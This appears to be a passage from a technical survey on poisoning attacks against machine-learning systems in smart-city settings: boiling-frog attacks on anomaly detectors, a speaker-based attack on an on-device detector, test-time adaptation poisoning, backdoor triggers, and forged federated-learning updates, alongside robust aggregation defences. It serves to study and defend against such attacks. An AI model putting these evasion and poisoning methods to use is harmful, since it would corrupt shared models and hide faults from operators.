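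This is a targeted attack. The attacker needs the detector to keep working on healthy readings, because a burst of false alarms would prompt someone to inspect it.

### Moving the boundary in small steps

Detectors that keep learning often train only on readings they have judged normal, so that they don't learn from faults. An attacker can get around this by sending readings just inside the boundary of what the detector accepts as normal. Each one shifts the boundary slightly, so the next can be a little more extreme. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the tale of a frog that fails to notice its water heating up.

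The best-known early experiments concern network traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, poisoned a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. The detector treats variation along these patterns as normal and flags the rest. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can first send extra, irregular traffic along the same route, so that PCA includes variation on that route among its main patterns. In the boiling-frog version, which *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* also covers, the attacker increases the extra traffic a little each time the detector retrains. Making the detector keep more patterns did not stop the attacks.

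Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far gradual poisoning can move a simpler detector. It keeps only the average c of its training readings, called the centroid, and flags any reading x for which

‖x − c‖ > r

where r is a fixed radius. Suppose a pump's vibration averages 100 units and the radius is 20, so the detector accepts anything from 80 to 120. A fault would produce 150 units. To hide it, the attacker must move the centroid from 100 to 130, or 1.5 radii.

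An attacker who controls every reading would start with 120, the highest value the detector accepts. With a memory of 1,000 readings, this raises the centroid by 0.02, so the next false reading can be 120.02. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other sequence moves this detector faster. How much effort the attack takes depends on how long old readings count. If the detector starts with n readings and every later one counts equally with them, i false readings shift the centroid by at most

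D = ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If the detector has a fixed memory of n readings, the shift is

D = i/n

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs at least this many false readings:

| Shift of the centroid | Every past reading counts | Fixed memory of 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1.5 radii | 3,482 | 1,500 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory makes a large shift impractical, but it also prevents the detector from following concept drift, as do the fast-decaying learning rates described earlier. More storage doesn't solve this problem, because the trade-off depends on how much weight the detector gives to old readings, and a device can calculate a running average without storing any readings.

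Kloft and Laskov also examined which reading a fixed memory should discard. Dropping a random reading gives the attacker the same progress on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Replacing the stored reading most similar to the new one keeps the memory varied, but in simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of false readings. The shift grew faster when each reading contained more measurements, and with enough measurements per reading, this rule was less secure than simple averaging.

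### How true readings limit the shift

So far the attacker has supplied every reading. If only a share ν of the readings are false, the true ones pull the centroid back, and the pull becomes stronger as the centroid moves away. Each false reading pulls outwards by one radius, while each true one pulls back by the current shift D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

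D = ν / (1 − ν)

If 5% of the readings are false, the limit is 0.053 radii, or about 1 unit for the pump, however long the attack lasts. To hide the fault at 150 units, the attacker would have to supply 60% of the readings.

This limit is less reassuring for a single sensor than for a web server that receives requests from thousands of people, because the calculation assumes that false readings arrive at random among true ones. Someone who distorts the pump's sensor for 72 minutes a day also falsifies only 5% of its readings, but every reading during those minutes is false. If the sensor reports once a second, the attacker needs 25 minutes to send the 1,500 readings that hide the fault. True readings would later undo the shift, so the attacker would have to attack just before the fault.

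The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all true readings. If the centroid has moved to 115, the detector accepts values from 95 to 135, and a healthy reading of 90 sets off a false alarm. The detector then doesn't train on that reading, so it no longer helps to pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the share of true readings that cause alarms exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning. With this rule, the bound becomes

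D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% false readings and α at 0.5%, it rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. They suggest collecting new readings for a period such as 24 hours before training on them, to estimate the false-alarm rate before each update. But a genuine change in the pump would also cause false alarms, so the detector might stop learning just when it needs to adapt.

They tested the theory on 2,950 genuine requests to a web server and 69 recorded attacks of 20 types. In the first test, the attacker controlled all the traffic and the detector stored 250 requests. Hiding an attack required at most about 88 false requests, or 35% of the number stored. They calculated that an attacker with limited control would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. A simulation of one type closely matched the theory, with poisoning failing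 at 14% and succeeding at 16%, compared with a calculated minimum of 15.2%.

These shares are low because all 20 types of attack lay close to the boundary, no more than 0.18 radii outside it. The pump fault lies 1.5 radii outside, so hiding it takes a share of 60%. A slight fault is therefore much easier to hide than a severe one. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the detector's current state, reasoning that someone who can listen to the same traffic can calculate nearly the same average.

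Autoencoders may be harder to poison gradually than detectors that track a single average. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders trained online to detect attacks on industrial control systems and found them fairly robust. A plausible reason is that the measurements of a physical process depend on one another. A reading halfway between healthy and faulty may match neither state, in which case an autoencoder would flag it. A detector that tracks only an average doesn't check how measurements relate, so it can accept each small step towards the fault.

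### Using drift detection to hide a fault

Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, used the detector's own method of adapting to concept drift to hide a fault without gradual steps.

The detector is a small autoencoder designed for edge devices. It has one hidden layer of 10 units. The weights into this layer keep their initial values, and training changes only the weights from it to the output. After each new reading, a formula computes the best values for these output weights without storing past readings. All readings count equally, so a network that has already trained on many of them changes little with each new one, like the centroid with unlimited memory.

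A network this small may not be able to learn several kinds of normal behaviour, such as those of a machine that runs at two speeds. The detector can therefore contain several networks, called instances, and judges each reading by the instance that reconstructs it best. It adds an instance when it detects drift, which it does by comparing the average of the training readings with the average of later ones. It scales the distance between the two averages so that it equals 1 just after training. In the experiment, a scaled distance above 2 counted as drift.

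The researchers attached a vibration sensor to two identical cooling fans, glued together so that both shook the same sensor. A weight on one blade of the second fan simulated a fault. Running only the first fan represented the normal state, and running only the second represented the faulty one. It was already known that sound can distort the output of this kind of sensor. The attack had five steps:

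1. The user starts the training phase with the healthy fan running. The detector trains its first instance on true readings.
2. The attacker turns on a speaker. The sensor now reports a vibration like that of the unbalanced fan, although the healthy fan is still running normally.
3. The average of the incoming readings moves away from the training average. The drift value rises above 2, and the detector treats the change as a new normal state.
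4. The detector trains a second instance on the false readings, and the attacker turns the speaker off.
5. After training, the unbalanced fan runs. The first instance reconstructs its vibration badly, but the second does so well enough to stay below the alarm threshold. The detector reports "normal".

Without the speaker, the same detector with the same alarm threshold recognised the unbalanced fan as abnormal.

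The attack works because the detector raises an alarm only when every instance reconstructs a reading badly, so adding an instance can only remove alarms. The new instance also has no history of true readings to limit the influence of the false ones. Since the first instance is unchanged, healthy readings still pass. False alarms therefore do not rise, so Kloft and Laskov's safeguard would not stop this attack.

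The attacker must be near the sensor during training, which the user starts and ends, and must know in advance how the fault will appear in the sensor's readings. The experiment also assumes that the user checks neither the readings nor the training. A user who knew that the fan had one normal state might wonder why the detector had two instances. A detector that kept adding instances after installation would give the attacker more time, but Ino and colleagues did not test one.

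The researchers tested a single type of fault on a cooling fan in a laboratory, and they report no success rate over repeated attempts. A small single-board computer collected the readings, but the detection ran on a PC, so the experiment shows a weakness in the detection method, not an attack on a complete edge device. The researchers set the alarm threshold by hand. The second instance hides the fault only if its error stays below that threshold, so a lower threshold might have exposed the attack, though possibly with more false alarms. The speaker used audible sound, which someone nearby could have noticed, although the researchers also distorted the sensor's readings with ultrasound in a separate test.

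### Intrusion detectors for connected devices

City networks also need to detect attacks on their connected devices, and many intrusion detectors learn from examples that people have labelled as normal or malicious. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared how four such models respond to poisoning. They tested logistic regression, which weighs all the features in one formula; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a gradient boosting machine, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors; and a deep neural network.

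The researchers used three public collections of traffic from connected devices. CICIoT2023 covers 105 devices and 33 types of attack, Edge-IIoTset covers industrial equipment, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from devices infected with two kinds of malicious software. They used between one and just over two million records from each. They poisoned the training data in four ways, then retrained every model:

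| Attack | What it changes | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Gives records the wrong label | Accuracy falls by up to 40%, most for logistic regression and the neural network; the tree models also lose noticeably |
| Outlier injection | Adds extreme or noisy values | Logistic regression and the neural network lose considerably on CICIoT2023; the tree models stay accurate on the other two collections |
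| Feature impersonation | Makes malicious records resemble normal ones | Logistic regression and the neural network fall sharply on CICIoT2023; little effect on the other two collections |
| Synthetic outliers | Adds artificial abnormal records | Logistic regression loses moderately on CICIoT2023; the other models are largely stable |

The tree models are probably less affected by extreme values because each split in a tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold. A value a thousand times too large has the same effect as one slightly above the threshold, whereas in a logistic regression it can distort the whole formula.

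Wulnye and colleagues do not state poisoning rates, so it is unclear whether a 40% loss required 5% false records or half the data. They also show each model's losses only in charts, without exact figures. The study therefore supports a ranking of the models but not an estimate of how much poisoning a city's detector could withstand.

A model can also have high overall accuracy but detect rare classes poorly, as in the experiment by Nwokoye and colleagues. On the clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest was 99.29% accurate, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 74.24%. Poisoning meant to hide one rare type of attack might therefore change accuracy very little.

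Label flipping did the most damage, but it requires access to labels, so a detector that learns normal traffic without them is not exposed to it. The closest equivalent is to generate malicious traffic while the detector is learning, which requires no access to records. Federated training would add the risk of model poisoning.

### Cameras that adapt after installation

A traffic camera's model may have learned from clear photographs and then have to work in fog, rain or darkness. Test-time adaptation lets it adjust to such conditions by changing its parameters as it classifies new images, although nobody has labelled them. TENT, one of the simplest methods, makes the model more certain of its own answers. It reduces the entropy

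H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it strongly favours one. If the model gives a foggy image a 60% chance of showing a van and a 40% chance of showing a truck, TENT adjusts the parameters to make "van" more likely. This helps if the vehicle is a van. If an attacker has altered pictures of trucks to look slightly more like vans to the model, the same update teaches it to mistake trucks for vans.

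Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, used an attack called TePA on four adaptation methods and found them generally vulnerable. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such results overstate the danger because the attackers have unrealistic advantages. TePA feeds the model all the poisoned images before any genuine ones. Another attack, DIA, requires the model's current parameters and access to other users' images.

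DIA also places poisoned images in the same batch as the genuine images it targets. Many adaptation methods standardise images using the average properties of the batch, so the poisoned images can immediately corrupt the model's predictions for the genuine ones. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because it can work without the model learning anything false.

Su and colleagues tested a grey-box attacker who knows the original model but not its updated parameters. The attacker sees only their own images and the model's answers to them, and must poison the model while others are using it. To track the updates, the attacker retrains a copy of the original model to give the same answers as the live one. Against TENT, attacks designed on the copy worked as well as attacks designed on the live model.

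They developed two attacks for these conditions. One makes the model uncertain among all the wrong classes, which causes large updates in methods such as TENT. The other makes it confident in a wrong class, so that the images pass a filter for uncertain answers. Both keep the altered images similar to genuine ones in the model's internal layers, so that what the model learns from them carries over to other people's images. The confident attack on EATA, a method that filters out uncertain images, raised the error rate to 45.2% with this constraint and only 20.2% without it.

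The table shows the share of genuine CIFAR10-C images that the model misclassified. CIFAR10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other disturbances. Su and colleagues modified TePA and DIA to follow the more realistic rules.

| Adaptation method | No attack | DIA, modified | TePA, modified | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
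| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The older attacks lose much of their effect under realistic rules. Across the seven methods tested, DIA raised the average error rate from 18.3% to 20.1%, and TePA raised it to 21.7%. But on CIFAR100-C, which has ten times as many classes, TePA still raised RPL's error rate from 47.1% to 82.0%. This result and those of the new attacks confirm that simple methods are vulnerable even to an attacker with limited knowledge. The earlier conclusion is much less convincing for methods such as CoTTA and ROID. No attack on CIFAR10-C raised their error rates by more than about three percentage points when the attacker spread the poisoned images evenly over time, as in the table. The largest increase was just under five points when the attacker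 concentrated the images in a short period.

A model that did not adapt misclassified 43.8% of the CIFAR10-C images. Poisoned TENT did much worse than this, and poisoned EATA did about the same. On ImageNet-C, a larger set of distorted photographs, the unadapted model misclassified 82.1% of the images. All four methods tested there remained more accurate than the unadapted model under every attack, so turning adaptation off to avoid poisoning would have made the results worse.

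Fairly simple features protect the stronger methods. When Su and colleagues made a TENT-like method ignore images with uncertain answers, its error rate under the uncertainty attack fell from 73.9% to 35.9%. Also requiring consistent answers for several altered versions of the same image reduced it to 20.1%. The combination cut the error rate under the confident attack from 54.1% to 24.0%. However, processing several versions of each image takes an edge device more time and energy.

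Even the more realistic test gives the attacker a lot of control. The attacker poisoned half of all the images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, enough for a person to notice. The attacker also submitted altered files directly to a model that other people were using. This is closer to a city server that accepts photographs from residents than to a fixed street camera, where an attacker would have to tamper with the video feed or find a disturbance that still works when filmed.

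## Poisoned participants in federated learning, and rules that limit them

If 50 neighbourhood nodes train one shared model through federated learning, the damage from false readings at a single node depends largely on the rule the server uses to combine their contributions. Researchers disagree about how strict that rule needs to be.

### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the shared parameters θ to every node. Node k trains on its own readings, arrives at parameters θₖ and returns the difference, its update:

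uₖ = θₖ − θ

The server then calculates new shared parameters:

θ_new = θ + Σ wₖuₖ

where the weights wₖ add up to 1.

Poisoned readings take effect during training, when the node's uncompromised software computes a correct update from false data. For the demand model with one parameter, the update might be −1.00, meaning that demand in this node's readings rises by 1 kW less per degree of cold than the current model predicts. The server receives only that number, so it can't tell whether the cause was an attacker, a broken weather sensor or a real change, such as homes replacing their electric heaters.

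Collecting the readings on the server would defeat a main purpose of federated learning, which is to keep them private. Some systems hide even the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum. Most protective rules require the server to compare nodes' updates, which secure aggregation in its basic form prevents. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the industrial platforms it reviewed do not use secure aggregation.

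The weights are another weak point, because the server usually sets them in proportion to the amount of data each node reports and can't check those reports. If 49 nodes have equal amounts of data and a 50th claims a hundred times as much as each of them, the 50th receives 67% of the total weight.

### What the attacker changes

Label flipping changes the labels of training samples but not the inputs. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common scheme replaces label y with 9 − y, so a 3 becomes a 6. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) also tried a variant in which the attacker trains a separate model and gives each sample the label that is least likely according to that model. They found that more flipped data produces a larger update, so their attackers created extra samples by adding noise to existing ones. Limiting how much data each participant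 may contribute was an effective defence.

The closest experiment to a city service is the federated anomaly detector for vehicle networks described earlier. Flipping every label on the 70 best vehicles brought average accuracy close to random guessing. The equivalent attack on a demand forecast is to pair real weather data with false demand figures.

In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the inputs so slightly that a person checking them would probably notice nothing. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a signal, called a trigger, to some training inputs and usually gives them a false label, so that the model learns to connect the trigger with that label. A network of traffic cameras might learn to classify any van with a certain sticker as a bicycle. It would still classify other vans correctly, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

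| Attack | Inputs | Labels | Update | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | True | False | Node computes it normally | Lower accuracy, overall or for certain classes |
| Clean-label poisoning | Slightly altered | Correct | Node computes it normally | Chosen inputs misclassified |
| Hidden trigger in the data | Some contain a signal | Usually false where the signal appears | Node computes it normally | Errors only when the signal appears |
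| Model poisoning | True or false | True or false | Attacker sets or alters it | Any of the above, often stronger |

An attacker who poisons data can produce only updates that training on some dataset would produce. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can enter any value. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers, whose gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. Wingarz and colleagues report that a single participant can poison a shared model in one round through model poisoning, and that models take longer to recover from targeted model poisoning than from untargeted data poisoning. An attacker can plant a hidden trigger, or "backdoor", by either method, so the term alone doesn't indicate how much access the attacker had.

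### A clean-label attack with 1% poisoned data

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, tested a clean-label attack in a system with a cloud server and ten edge participants, one of them malicious. The server chose five participants at random each round. The participants trained an image classifier on three standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, spread evenly among them.

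The attacker wants the shared model to assign one particular image to a wrong class, for example to classify a certain cat as a dog. Training on that image with a false label would achieve this, but the label would give the attack away. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that training on them changes the model in nearly the same direction. The alterations minimise

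1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_target is the gradient for the cat with the false label and g_poison is the gradient for the altered dogs with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The model then learns to misclassify the cat without ever training on it.

The attacker waits until the model is nearly trained, around round 80 of 100. Early in training, the model is still changing a great deal, and later honest updates would cancel the effect. A city model that keeps learning after installation is nearly trained most of the time, so the attack would be easy to time, though concept drift might still erase its effect.

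In ten attempts, each with a different target image, the attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy, about 95% before the attack, fell by only 0.2%. Smaller amounts of poisoned data needed more rounds:

| Share of the malicious participant's data poisoned | Rounds of training | Passes over local data per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 5 |
| 5% | 250 | 5 |
| 1% | 800 | 10 |

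The 1% refers to the malicious participant's own data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images divided among ten participants, that is at most 50 images, or 0.1% of the total. However, the attacker controlled 10% of the participants. At one round a day, 800 rounds would take more than two years.

The baseline was Poison Frogs, an earlier clean-label attack. Yang and colleagues report a 33% success rate for it when the attacker poisoned all the data, and 2% otherwise. Ten attempts can't produce either rate, so the baseline may have been tested with a different number of trials or a different measure of success.

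The evidence that the alterations are invisible is also inconsistent. The study reports an average signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels, which means a typical change of about a quarter of one level on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. But the attack allowed changes of up to 16, presumably on the same scale, and a separate table in the study gives quite different similarity scores.

Yang and colleagues say the attack gets past Krum and similar protective rules, but the table of results against four rules is weak evidence for this. It repeats the numbers of rounds and the 100% success rate from the test without protection, and it pairs each rule with a different share of poisoned data.

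This attack goes beyond data poisoning because the malicious participant also changes its training to keep its model close to the shared one, which requires control of the software. Someone who could only alter the images would not have this disguise and would need another way to obtain the shared parameters used in the gradients.

### Forged updates from a graph autoencoder

*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model poisoning attack that needs no training data. A malicious device overhears the updates that honest devices send by radio and uses them to construct a false update.

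The device first represents the honest models as a graph, a set of points joined by links that record how similar the models are. An autoencoder compresses this graph and reconstructs it in an altered form. The device combines the altered similarities with the features of the honest models to produce a false model w_a, choosing it to

maximise F(w_shared) subject to ‖w_a − wₙ‖ ≤ D for every honest device n

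Here F is the loss of the shared model after the server includes the false model, wₙ is the model of honest device n, and D is the greatest distance the attacker expects to go undetected.

In the main experiment, five honest and two malicious devices trained for 100 rounds. Accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The study doesn't report the same system's accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much the attack reduced it. Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier reached 86.6% without an attack, but in a different system.

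Li and colleagues used three malicious devices to test whether the attack could be hidden. The false models were closer to the shared model than the honest ones were, while those from an older model poisoning attack were much further away. A filter that looks for distant models would therefore catch the older attack but miss the new one. The server averaged the models, so it is unclear whether the attack would work against a median or Krum. Two of seven devices is also a large share. Encrypting the updates in transit would keep the attacker from seeing the information the method needs.

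A related model poisoning attack, by some of the same researchers, aims instead to make the shared model unfair to individual devices. In *Explainable Graph Attention-Driven Fairness Manipulation for Federated Learning in EdgeIoT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues measured unfairness as the statistical difference between a device's own model and the shared one. With five attackers, unfairness was 70.2% greater than under an existing model poisoning attack and 85.4% greater than when attackers sent random noise. The researchers call the false updates hard to detect, but they also report that these updates had a lower cosine similarity to the shared model than honest updates did, which should make them easier to detect.

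### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying participants. Suppose ten nodes with equal weights send updates to the demand model's single parameter. Eight send 0.10, and the two poisoned nodes send −1.00.

The mean is (8 × 0.10 − 2 × 1.00) / 10 = −0.12. Updates from eight nodes would make the shared model predict a steeper rise in demand in cold weather, but the mean moves it in the opposite direction.

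With an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two. Here both are 0.10, so the median is 0.10. It would still be 0.10 if the poisoned nodes sent −1,000. In a model with many parameters, the server takes the median of each parameter separately.

The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Removing two from each end leaves six updates of 0.10, so the result is 0.10. Removing only one from each end leaves a poisoned update in the average, which becomes −0.04. The operator therefore has to estimate in advance how many nodes an attacker might control.

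Krum selects a single update that lies close to many others. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then chooses the one with the lowest score. With ten updates and a tolerance of two attackers, it uses the six nearest neighbours. An honest update has at least six identical neighbours, so it scores 0. A poisoned update has one identical neighbour and five at a distance of 1.10, so it scores 5 × 1.21 = 6.05. Krum therefore selects the honest value, 0.10. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to choose several updates and averages them.

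Shejwalkar and colleagues favour a simpler rule, norm-bounding, which shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit and then averages all the updates. With a limit of 0.20, the two poisoned updates shrink to −0.20 and the average is 0.04. This step is in the right direction but less than half as long as it should be.

The same study compared the accuracy of these rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed:

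| Rule | Result for the ten updates | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.12 | 86.6% |
| Median | 0.10 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean, two removed from each end | 0.10 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 0.10 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.10 | 86.2% |
| Norm-bounding, limit of 0.20 | 0.04 | 86.6% |

The researchers also object that the computation required by Krum and Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of updates. This matters for a service that combines 5,000 updates in a round, because it has to compare about 12.5 million pairs. With 50 nodes, there are only 1,225 pairs.

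### When honest districts look like attackers

The same ten updates could come from a city without an attacker. Suppose the two nodes that sent −1.00 serve districts where most homes have just replaced electric heaters with heat from a central plant, so electricity demand there really does rise less in cold weather. Their updates have little effect on the median, and the shared model keeps forecasting too much demand in those districts on cold evenings.

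Robust rules can lose accuracy when participants' data differ. Krum reached only 46.9% because it keeps one participant's update and discards the rest, losing most of what the others have learned. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy in the same test. But the test had 1,000 participants, so those with unusual data were probably not the only ones of their kind. In a city with 50 nodes, the harbour or the university may be the only district of its kind.

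Alhawas and Rassam also warn that differences between participants can weaken robust aggregation and anomaly detection at the edge. One remedy they describe, FedProx, adds a penalty during each node's training to keep its model close to the shared one. This would make honest updates more alike, but it would also limit how much nodes in unusual districts learn about what makes those districts different. An attacker who controls a node's update could ignore the penalty.

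A city could instead compare updates only among similar districts, for example by combining those from residential districts separately from those from industrial ones. However, an attacker needs fewer nodes to control a smaller group. If 50 nodes form ten groups of five, and the server takes the median within each group and then the median of the ten results, three compromised nodes control a group. An attacker with 15 well-chosen nodes therefore controls five groups, which is enough to supply one of the two middle values and move the final result as far as they like. With a single median of all 50 nodes, the attacker would need 25. The layered systems that combine updates at local gateways would have the same problem.

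### Attackers who stay within the accepted range

In practice, honest updates vary, so attackers can send false values that fall within the honest range. Suppose the eight honest nodes send 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, with a mean and median of 0.10. Two attackers agree to send 0.04, the same as the lowest honest value. The median falls to 0.085 and the trimmed mean to 0.083. No update looks unusual, yet the shared model takes a step about 15% too short, and the attackers can do the same in every round. Sending −1.00 would have lowered the median no further.

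An attack called Little Is Enough, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, applies this idea to every parameter:

u_false = ū + zσ

where ū is the average of the honest updates that the attackers can see, σ is the standard deviation of each parameter, and z sets how far they move from the average. In the example σ is 0.038, so z = −1.5 gives roughly 0.04. Later attacks search for the largest harmful change that a particular rule will still accept.

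Krum has a different weakness in models with many parameters. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each. These differences add up, so any two honest updates are about 1.4 apart. Two colluding nodes both send the exact average with one parameter shifted by 1, a hundred times its normal variation. Their update is also about 1.4 from each honest one. Because the colluders' updates are identical, each has a neighbour at distance zero and scores better than the honest nodes, so Krum is likely to choose the false update. A median would remove the shift because it treats each parameter separately.

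*XFED* (2026) presents a model poisoning attack that doesn't require the malicious participants to coordinate. It was tested against SignGuard, a rule that filters updates by their size and the signs of their values. The reported attack impact, a measure of lost accuracy, was 22.47 with 5% of participants malicious and 73.22 with 20%, a loss that left the model almost unusable.

False data can also make honest nodes behave as if they were colluding. If all 50 nodes take the temperature from the same public weather feed, an attacker who falsifies the feed shifts every update in a similar way without breaking into any node. These rules all rely on a majority of unpoisoned updates, which no longer exists.

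### How many nodes an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on untargeted poisoning assumes far too many compromised participants, often 20% to 50% of the total. For Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into the devices, avoid detection and keep the malicious software up to date. Someone with that much control could steal passwords or money more easily.

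They consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access. At those rates, plain averaging gave the following accuracy:

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
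| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The data poisoning results support the claim that such systems resist attack well, but the model poisoning results support it less, since two of the models lost nine or ten percentage points. The study also reports inconsistent figures for FEMNIST, elsewhere giving losses of about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. The evidence for robust rules is clearer. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack caused a loss of more than 1 point at the realistic rates.

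Much of this resistance comes from random selection. If a server picks 50 phones and 0.1% of all phones are compromised, about 95% of rounds include no attacker, and the updates in those rounds can repair earlier damage. A city with 50 nodes would probably use all of them in every round, so one compromised node would take part every time and make up 2% of the participants. That is 20 times the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and 200 times the rate for model poisoning.

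In cross-silo learning, up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together, and all of them take part in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning is completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. They dismiss model poisoning as impractical because the participants have contracts with one another and professionals maintain their software. *PPFPL* (2025) also assumes that large organisations have good reputations, but it considers any malicious share below 50% realistic. Knowing that a system is cross-silo is therefore not enough to establish how many of its participants could be malicious.

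A city's edge nodes resemble a cross-silo system in number, but they may not be as well protected. Servers in locked substations under one company's control may be nearly as secure as a bank's, but computers in street cabinets may not be. Nodes from the same supplier are also likely to share software, and sometimes passwords, so a flaw that exposes one may expose them all. The number of compromised nodes could then jump from one to 50, with few cases in between, so a percentage taken from phone networks would be a poor guide.

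The damage from one compromised node depends on the attacker's access. If someone tampers with a few household meters, the neighbourhood's total and the node's update hardly change. If someone takes over the gateway and falsifies all its readings, the node might send −1.00 while the other 49 send 0.10. The mean would fall from 0.10 to 0.078, a noticeable but limited change. An attacker who controls the update itself could send −50, and the mean would become −0.90. Norm-bounding with a limit of 0.20 would keep the mean at 0.094. For a single node, Shejwalkar and colleagues' confidence in simple defences seems justified, but their confidence in plain averaging does not apply here.

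Newer work by Chen and colleagues supports part of their argument. It re-tested six hidden-trigger attacks with 100 participants, of whom the server selected ten per round. Between 1% and 10% were malicious, the participants differed in data, speed and connection quality, and the server used plain averaging. An attacker would have to compromise about 71 of the 100 participants to get at least four of them into 99% of rounds, but only four in a city where every node takes part in every round.

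Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the data sets. Under more realistic conditions, results varied widely. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective but three others were much less so. On Purchase100, one attack had a high success rate at one setting but also made normal accuracy collapse, which an operator would notice. Several attacks on images and text still worked well. The study leaves out results for untargeted attacks, so it doesn't directly test Shejwalkar and colleagues' main claim.

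*XFED* tests both kinds of system with 1% to 30% of participants malicious, and reports that its attack grows stronger as that percentage rises. The low end of this range is close to one compromised node in a city with a few dozen nodes, but the data are shopping records and handwritten digits. A test using real meter readings from 30 to 50 nodes, with one to five of them compromised, would be more informative than another experiment with images.

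Many installations might not use a robust rule. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer Krum or a similar defence. A city that keeps the usual default uses plain averaging, which lets a single node that controls its own update ruin the shared model.

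## Screening data and limiting updates on the device

Robust aggregation protects a shared model from its participants, but it does not protect a node that trains alone. In federated learning, the server receives only updates, so the readings still have to be checked on the node. Belgoumri and colleagues note that faults are easy to detect when a whole data set is visible across a network, and that federated learning removes this advantage.

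A node can discard suspicious readings before it trains on them, which is called data sanitisation. It can also train on every reading but limit how far any one of them moves the model. A good defence reduces the bias from poisoned data without making the model much slower to follow a genuine change. The one-feature model has a true label of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. If a random 20% of the labels are falsely set to 1, its slope is 0.1 too high on average. If the true slope later changes from 0.5 to 0.8, the undefended model reaches 0.7 after 11 clean samples.

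### Admissible ranges

The simplest check discards any reading outside two fixed limits. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a variant in which the learner moves an out-of-range sample to the nearest permitted value. An operator can set the limits from physical knowledge, such as the capacity of the cable that supplies a neighbourhood, so this defence needs no clean reference data.

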